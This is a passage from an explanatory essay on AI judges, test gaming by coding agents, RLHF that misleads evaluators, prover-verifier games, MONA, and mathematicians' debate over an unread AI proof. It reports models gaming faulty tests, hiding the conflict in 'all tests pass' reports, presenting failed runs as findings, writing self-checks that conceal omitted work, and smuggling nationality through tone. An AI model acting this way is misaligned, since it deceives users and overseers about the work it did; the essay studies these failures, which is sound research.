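In one respect, the rubrics helped the judge catch more than most human readers would. They required it to compare each paper with its code and experiment logs. The judge found 90 submissions in which the paper and the code did not match, and 68 papers that claimed work the agent had not done. A reviewer who saw only the paper could not have known this. Few reviewers would have gone through the files even if they had them, given that the NeurIPS reviewers didn't look up references. However, Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to confirm these verdicts on honesty.

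Two AI judges each marked the same 52 submissions four times, as a check on how consistent their verdicts were. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to only 57.7%. Claude was more consistent on individual points, but when its marks did change, the change more often affected a point that decided whether the submission passed. A company that wants to know how reliable its AI judge is should therefore run the judge several times and compare the final verdicts, because consistent scores on individual points can hide an inconsistent verdict.

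### An AI judge that passed nearly everything

Many companies use an AI judge without a detailed rubric. They give it the transcript of a conversation between a customer and an AI agent and ask whether the agent did its job. Im tested this approach on conversations between AI agents and simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents could look up and change records in a database, and had to follow a written policy. In one conversation, the agent cancels a customer's booking at their request, even though the policy does not allow it, and the conversation ends politely.

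Im evaluated 2,160 conversations in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript, including the agent's actions in the database.
- The same AI judge read the transcript and the policy.
- A simple rule, with no AI involved, compared whether the request called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

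The AI judge without the policy gave the same verdict on 98.2% of the conversations when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. Im takes this to mean that the judge is stable but measures something different. The counts behind the percentages suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge passed almost everything. It passed about 96% of the conversations, while the benchmark's scoring passed 53%. A judge that passed every conversation unread would have matched the benchmark's scoring 53% of the time, so reading the transcripts improved agreement by only about three points. The high self-agreement is also unimpressive, because two judges who each passed 96% of the conversations at random would agree on about 92% of them.

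The benchmark's answer key could be wrong, so Im and a colleague read 120 of the conversations and judged them without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that it should not have made. The AI judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit the judge's input, so he repeated the test with full transcripts and added stronger judges. These are the results for the weakest and strongest judges and the two methods that used no AI:

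| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed, out of 11 | Fully correct conversations it failed, out of 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made no real difference to the weak judge, but it made the strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so strict that it rejected most of the good work along with the bad. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the weak judge but still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. That rate is based on only 11 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from under a quarter to over four fifths.

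The simple rule's perfect score on forbidden changes largely follows from how those episodes were defined. An episode counted as one of the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule checks. Its low number of false rejections is more informative. The rule also doesn't check what the change was. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and the agent cancels another, the rule passes the agent because a change was due and one was made. Of the 53 conversations in which the readers thought the agent had handled the database wrongly, the rule missed 29, mostly because a necessary change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

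The comparison is also uneven because the rule and the benchmark's scoring both used information from the answer key that the AI judge did not have. A company could easily get the same advantage by listing which kinds of request should lead to a change. It could then catch an agent that changes a record when it should have refused, without using a model.

People found some of these judgements difficult too. When Im and his colleague first judged whether each agent had complied with the policy, they agreed on only 65% of the conversations. After they settled on a narrower definition and tried again, agreement rose to 74%. None of the four automatic methods matched their final labels on this question better than simply labelling every agent compliant. Low agreement between an AI judge and a person can therefore mean that the question is unclear, but that hardly explains the error on the cancelled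 booking, because the policy clearly prohibited the cancellation.

The agents in this study were two versions of GPT-4.1, which are old models, and the newest judges may do better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a smaller study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), also found that AI judges and mechanical checks catch different problems. It compared an AI judge with an automatic release check on 60 cases from a marketing chatbot, and the two agreed little more than would be expected by chance. The judge was given only the text of the replies, so it could not detect that a reply had come too slowly or that the system had sent the request to the wrong component. It did flag poor content that the automatic check had passed.

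### Human grades for Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a rubric based on what Epoch expects of a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the AI. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

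That doesn't mean 65% of the job is done. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have earned their marks on the easier points. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would have earned full marks on a rubric that required only a key finding with data behind it.

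In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The models do better on simpler charts. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

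*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. But when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

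Many benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so a combined score can miss differences in the parts of a job that need judgement. A buyer who relied on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model. But the 17-point gap comes from one organisation's tasks and reflects its idea of good work, so it might be smaller or even reversed elsewhere.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters even when the model isn't acting as a judge, because an agent working alone has to decide when its work is finished. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that would run them. It then wrote a second program to check that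 everything had run, but based it on the same incomplete list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete.

### Where AI judges and experts agree

AI judges can agree well with experts about which of two systems is better overall. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in most blind comparisons, and so did former journal editors (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The editors' agreement makes it unlikely that the AI judge chose those reviews only because of a preference for AI writing.

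Studies of AI-written reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than those by humans on five of seven criteria. But the editors' ratings are also a sense-check of the reviews, and a persuasive review could still miss an error in the paper.

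An AI judge and a person can agree on the overall winner but disagree on many individual cases. Suppose an AI judge and an editor each prefer the AI-written review in 80% of pairs, but choose independently. They would name the same overall winner and still disagree on 32% of the pairs. A company could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two models after hundreds of comparisons, and still want a person to decide whether a particular reply should go to a customer.

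## What happens to a check when an AI is trained to pass it?

Users' thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence of how good the flattering version of GPT-4o was, because training had already pushed the model towards whatever earns a thumbs-up. Training a model to satisfy a test suite, a rubric or a human reader can make that check less reliable in the same way.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of an AI's functions are bad, and that a test suite accepts 30% of the bad ones and rejects 2% of the good ones. Then 23% of the accepted functions are bad. Now suppose the developer trains the AI to pass that suite, and afterwards only 30% of its functions are bad. Most of the remaining faults are ones the suite can't detect, so it accepts 90% of the bad functions. The AI writes fewer bad functions than before, but the share of accepted functions that are bad rises to 28%.

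### Why effort moves towards whatever earns points

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem among employees. If a job has several duties and the employer rewards only those that are easy to measure, the employee has a reason to neglect the rest.

Suppose a programmer has 10 units of effort and puts *a* units into the tested part of a program and *b* units into the untested part. The program's true value is √*a* + √*b*, but its score is √*a*. The square roots mean that each extra unit put into a part adds less than the one before.

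| Effort on the tested part (*a*) | Effort on the untested part (*b*) | Score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving all the effort to the tested part raises the score from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of the loss comes at the end, so a little pressure to pass the tests is almost harmless, but pushing for a top score does a lot of damage. Moving the first unit of effort raises the score by 0.21 and lowers the true value by only 0.02, while moving the last unit raises the score by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

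The score also stops showing who does the best work. If all programmers split their effort evenly, each one's work is worth exactly twice its score, so ranking them by score is accurate. But a programmer who puts 6 units of effort into the tested part and none into the other scores 2.45, while one who splits 10 units evenly scores 2.24. The first programmer's work is worth only a little more than half as much as the second's.

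The example assumes that effort on one part comes at the expense of the other. Training often doesn't work that way, because a model that learns to understand databases will write better database code whether or not anyone tests it. The harm therefore depends on whether doing the job properly is the easiest way to pass.

### How often models game tests

Gaming a criterion means meeting it as written without doing what its author wanted it to ensure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that resembles the example above. Coding agents had to write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. They could run visible tests that covered each feature separately, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group records, and a hidden one might do both in a single query.

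The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which is too broad. They did find deliberate gaming, but an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Both problems leave the user with a broken program, but they need different remedies.

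Measuring gaming separately requires tasks that no honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests also contradicted one another. On simpler, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

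Stricter instructions greatly reduced gaming on the simpler problems. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 gamed 92% of these problems under a loosely worded request, but only 1% when the request told it to stop and report any faulty test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Adding a formal way to stop and ask for human help lowered it to 9%, though this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful gaming, but the agents then also did worse on the original tasks, which had no contradictory tests.

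Those models are now old, but in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer ones in September and October 2026. Each of 20 small tasks came with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. For example, one specification asked for a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers counted a run as gaming if the agent changed the tests or adapted its program to the faulty test.

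| Model | Runs that gamed the test, out of 120 | Gaming runs that clearly explained the conflict to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The agents had conflicting instructions to follow the specification and to treat passing all the tests as the condition for acceptance. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models gamed a test in 280 runs. Much of the original gaming therefore came from how the models resolved an ambiguity. The added guidance may work less well on bigger tasks, since GPT-5 still gamed more than half of the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench* under strict instructions.

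The ambiguity doesn't excuse the unclear reports. In 97% of the gaming runs, the model's written reasoning recognised the conflict, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Kimi usually explained it, which would let a user correct the test. Gemini never did, so a user who read "all tests pass" would have had no reason to look further. Asking a model about its principles beforehand would not have helped much either. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas about cutting corners, then gamed 86% of the coding tasks.

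Working conditions affected the rate for some models. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol that a human auditor would review every change lowered its rate from 97% to 75%. The same message lowered Kimi's from 95% to 43% but barely changed DeepSeek's or Qwen's. Among the three gaming models in the original plan, a history of failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. These breakdowns were exploratory, and the planned tests of pressure and auditing were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

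Agents also game tasks that they could complete honestly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, they confirmed gaming on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

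The newest models gamed tests less, and differences in the tasks compared don't fully explain the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had gamed 24 and Fable 5.1 gamed four. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same working environment. Most of the gaming relied on answers left within reach, so gaming may have fallen because fewer models could get at them. The audit also counted a task as gamed if any one passing attempt gamed it, which makes its percentages higher than the share of individual runs that involved gaming.

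Two other results from October 2026 differ. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Opus and Sonnet models reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half. Usually the agent stated a correct value that did not appear in anything it had run or read. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests models on designing research experiments, flagged no gaming in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0, and attributes this partly to careful prompts and task design.

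A gaming rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a team has to audit some of its own passing work to learn its own rate. These studies also examine finished models, so they can't show how much of the gaming came from training on tests. Measuring that requires comparing a model before and after training.

### Training on people's approval

A *reward model* is an AI that imitates people's ratings, and training another AI on its predictions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People miss many errors even in work that wasn't optimised to please them, and RLHF could make this worse by rewarding errors that people don't notice.

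Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This was close to how people had judged programs in a pilot, where they wrote two or three simple tests.

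The researchers then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each time to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

| Task | Reward | Rise in approval | False passes before training | False passes after training |
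| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more correct after training, but people approved it more often. To compare false passes fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions and programming tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

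The programs written after training were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs were good at passing. In one case, the program written before training passed 58% of the full test suite and the one written after training passed 27%, but only the second passed every test the evaluator wrote. Training on a weak formal criterion had also weakened the human check, because people were using much the same criterion.

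When the researchers rewarded the models for actually being correct, their work became more correct and its errors misled people far less often. So the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reward was much worse than anything a competent developer would use. They read the study's code and found that it cut each passage during training to less than an eighth of the model's already small reading limit. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either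 A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, one of the three. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%. With the story available, the model could earn reward more easily by answering correctly than by just sounding correct.

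The cause of the original result is still uncertain. Chandna and colleagues also removed the story again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose. That fall was the sign of gaming in the original. The missing story therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they say in their summary that it is. The older model or the lack of written reasoning may also have contributed.

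Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators also lack time to read everything. That is reasonable to study, and someone who approves a long report after reading only its conclusion is in a similar position. But their paper never mentioned the omission and presented the training as ordinary practice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the rise in false passes still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. It shows that training with a reward that doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones can produce more convincing errors, but it is weak evidence about what happens with a better reward. The programming result is also in doubt because the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and neither group reran that experiment with the full text. Chandna and colleagues accept that the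 danger is real and has appeared in products trained on users' ratings.

No one checked whether the 28% of answers that the repaired model still got wrong were more convincing than before. If they were, and the false-pass rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original study, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would still fall from 24% to 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Users would be better off overall, but worse at spotting the remaining errors.

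### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The training methods described so far are forms of *outcome-based training*, which rewards an AI for its final result, regardless of how it got there. *Process-based training* instead rewards steps that a supervisor judges to be sound.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which happens to be correct, so outcome-based training gives it full reward. This makes the model more likely to do the same with 13/34, where crossing out the threes gives the wrong answer. A supervisor who reads the steps would reject the method the first time, but reading every step takes much longer than comparing an answer with a key.

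Outcome-based training can also make the steps harder to read, because the reward does not depend on *legibility*, which is how easily a competent person can follow and check a piece of work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

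The researchers tried to restore legibility with a game between two models. A large *prover* writes solutions and a much smaller *verifier* judges them. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
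3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role is meant to keep the verifier from weakening. Without it, the verifier would see few clever errors, and the prover could learn to persuade it with bad work. Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the model's solutions before training, and much more often correct.

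The model trained to write legible solutions was correct less often than the model trained only for accuracy, a loss called the *legibility tax*. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how the work will be used. If a program can check every answer, readable steps add little, but if a person has to decide which answers to trust, they may accept fewer wrong answers from a slightly less accurate model whose steps they can follow.

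The method worked with verifiers about a thousandth of the prover's size. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues had answer keys for all their problems, and the maths was easy enough for a person to check most solutions if given more than 45 seconds, so the study doesn't establish that the game would help people check work beyond their own ability. The game also produced a model that was good at writing subtly wrong solutions. People found its errors harder to spot in later rounds, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

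Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model trains only to find correct answers, and a separate "translator" then learns to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. A reader who checks the translation learns whether the answer is right but not necessarily how the first model found it, as with Lean proofs that differ from the English argument.

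### Approving a step before seeing its result

In most reinforcement learning, a step also earns credit for the rewards that come after it. This teaches the model to plan ahead, but it can also teach the model to use an early step to weaken a later check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of process-based training to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

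The difference is in how much credit each step receives. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards for successive steps, ordinary training credits the first step with

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

(often giving less weight to later rewards). MONA credits it with

*r*₁ + *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is a supervisor's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans made of steps that look useful to the supervisor.

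In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered difficult cases. The program's score depended on passing the tests the model had just written.

Suppose a demanding set of tests and a trivial set both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes 60% of the demanding tests or 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the correctness score when it rewards the test-writing step. The total is 1.5 for the demanding set and 1.9 for the trivial one, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards that step with 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easier.

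The experiment's results largely matched this arithmetic. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too simple, and programs that scored well on them but badly on a better set of tests the model had never seen. With MONA, the measured scores were lower, but the programs did better on the unseen tests. Both methods used the same judge and rewards. MONA's main advantage over finding and penalising each form of gaming is that it did not need a judge that could recognise the trick.

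In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

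A monitor also penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty probably did not teach the model to be subtle. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the information. It seems to have avoided mentioning nationality from the start.

MONA also prevented gaming in a small simulated world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. All three experiments were designed to make multi-step gaming possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. In the programming experiment, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The results show that MONA can work, but not how well it would work on the long, messy tasks that coding agents now take on.

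The supervisor has to judge each step without using its actual consequences. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried replacing that judgement with a forecast. A fixed copy of a model made a decision using the rewritten application, and the quality of that decision determined the approval given to the rewrite. The hidden nationality signals came back because they helped the fixed copy too. This rules out saving money by automatically scoring steps on how well things turn out.

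If training ignores results, the model can't learn a good strategy that no supervisor understands. AlphaGo's move 37 was rewarded because it helped win the game, but a human supervisor asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss and think MONA makes most sense where the final score is unreliable and people can't judge the safety of an unfamiliar plan. They advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, whose risks they thought were still limited, and recommended better monitoring first.

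MONA also does not prevent gaming that takes only one step. The model in the programming experiment could still have written a program that hard-coded the expected test answers. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply, and a model can learn to make a bad step sound useful to the supervisor who approves it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest making each step no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately. If a step is a thousand-line change and the supervisor only skims it, training will reward changes that look good at a glance.

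## What is lost when people stop reading the work?

People who stop reading the work may no longer understand it, may lose the skill to do it or check it themselves, and may fail to notice that the formal criterion is wrong. They risk these losses even if the criterion catches nearly all errors. Still, a supervisor who only skims the work may as well consider not reading it at all, which saves a great deal of time and lets very few errors through if the criterion is as strict as a proof checker.

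Mathematics is the easiest place to separate understanding from certainty. A proof checker can remove nearly all doubt that a theorem is true, even when nobody understands why it is true. If mathematicians are still dissatisfied with such a proof, they must want something besides certainty.

### Proof as a social process

The argument is older than modern AI. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many people test it, not because one referee approved every line. The author explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes in it. If they find it interesting, they tell others, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Each use is another test, because a false theorem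 will sooner or later contradict something. They thought program verifications were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. Programs also change constantly, and a small change can have large effects, so somebody would have to keep redoing the verification.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year in a *Letter to the Editor* that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. He thought they offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a kind of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

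The 1979 argument predicted reliability poorly. Fonseca and colleagues spent eight months looking for bugs in verified protocols and found none, and a handful of programs took about a day to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But in *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renewed the argument in response to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. They object that somebody has to check the definitions behind each formal statement, that proof-checking software is fallible, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct.

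They overstate the first two objections. They predict that for truly interesting theorems, arguments over the definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure. But the Riemann hypothesis already had a vetted statement in Mathlib, and its proof passed. They also blame the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture on blind spots shared by Lean's kernel and nanoda, but the two programs had separate bugs.

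DeMillo and Lipton point out that a machine's verdict, even when correct, conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They think a proof is valuable because other people can use its techniques on different problems. They put a manuscript's utility at "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking out of it.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, used the four-colour theorem as an example of missing understanding. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, which caused a controversy. Thurston thought the critics believed the theorem but still wanted to know why it was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out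 the first 10,000 primes and then realise they have no use for the list.

Writing down every detail doesn't necessarily convey this kind of understanding. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, a speed, and the best straight-line approximation near a point. The differences start to disappear when we translate them into precise formal definitions. He also says a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same specialty in a few minutes, while the same proof takes an hour to present in a lecture and hours or days to read in a paper of 15 to 20 pages. Lean code is even more formal than the paper. It includes every detail but none of the pictures or gestures that make the conversation quick.

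Thurston had seen a field suffer because its results came faster than explanations of them. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard to follow for anyone who didn't share his background. Within a few years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, although he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined the work. This is his own account, but it is useful evidence that a field can shrink even when its new theorems are true.

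Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, defended rigour in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They called Thurston a mathematician of extraordinary power and warned that he shouldn't assume the informal channels he learned from would work for others. They also mentioned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles presented it in lectures in June 1993, but it had a gap that he did not repair until September 1994. Readers can be mistaken in thinking they understand a proof, so their understanding does not replace a strict check.

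Checking only whether a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was valid would have missed most of what made Wiles's proof matter. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990. Such a proof would have settled whether the theorem was true, but mathematicians would still have needed to find the ideas that made the human proof important. Wiles worked with Galois representations, which translate questions about equations into questions about symmetry. Other mathematicians extended his methods, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis also uses Galois representations. Tao (2026) argues more generally in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI systems owe their success in mathematics to theories that people spent centuries reworking into a form they could teach.

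### The unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof as code with a short announcement and no paper. He wrote that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that he had padded it as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. The proof had passed Kevin Buzzard's four questions, but he remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*.

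De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such a result lacks what has made proofs special. For most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true and could pass those ideas on. Their readers could in principle check the proof themselves, so they didn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem. Mathematicians have come to regard formal proofs as the ideal because a machine can confirm every step. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal, in which a proof must be intelligible and shareable.

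Part of this dispute is over what "proof" means. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof if a proof only has to establish the theorem, but it doesn't have one yet if people must also be able to follow the argument. The choice of definition doesn't change any fact about prime numbers.

The point about relying on somebody's word is more substantial. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers instead of trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. But they still have to trust the people who wrote the checkers, and they learn nothing about zeta functions from the rerun.

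### What an unread theorem is good for

DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say an unreadable proof has no utility. People can use a true statement without knowing why it is true. The search for large prime numbers, which cryptography needs, is a good example.

In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number *n* is prime. The test takes a smaller number *a* and does a short calculation that every prime passes. A number with smaller factors can also pass for some values of *a*. But if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, it must fail for some *a* no larger than 2(ln *n*)², a bound that Eric Bach proved in 1990. For a number of 100 digits, ln *n* is at most about 230, so it is enough to try

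2 × 230.3² ≈ 106,000

values of *a*. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that this test needs. If *n* passes all those trials it is now certainly prime, and the person running the test needs to know nothing about the 17 million lines behind that guarantee.

The practical gain is small, because software already tries random values of *a* until the risk of error is negligible, and other methods can prove that a number is prime. But many theorems begin with "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true", and all those that need only this version of it now hold unconditionally. DeMillo and Lipton reply that interesting work built on a conjecture stays valid either way, and that nobody goes through the literature removing the condition. That is a fair description of a mathematician looking for ideas, but not of someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

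Mathematicians also rely on many theorems whose human-written proofs they haven't read. Thurston recalls learning as a student that he could cite a generally accepted result without reading the papers behind it in full. De Toffoli and Duede accept this and add that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, so an unread formal proof is often safer to build on than an unread human one.

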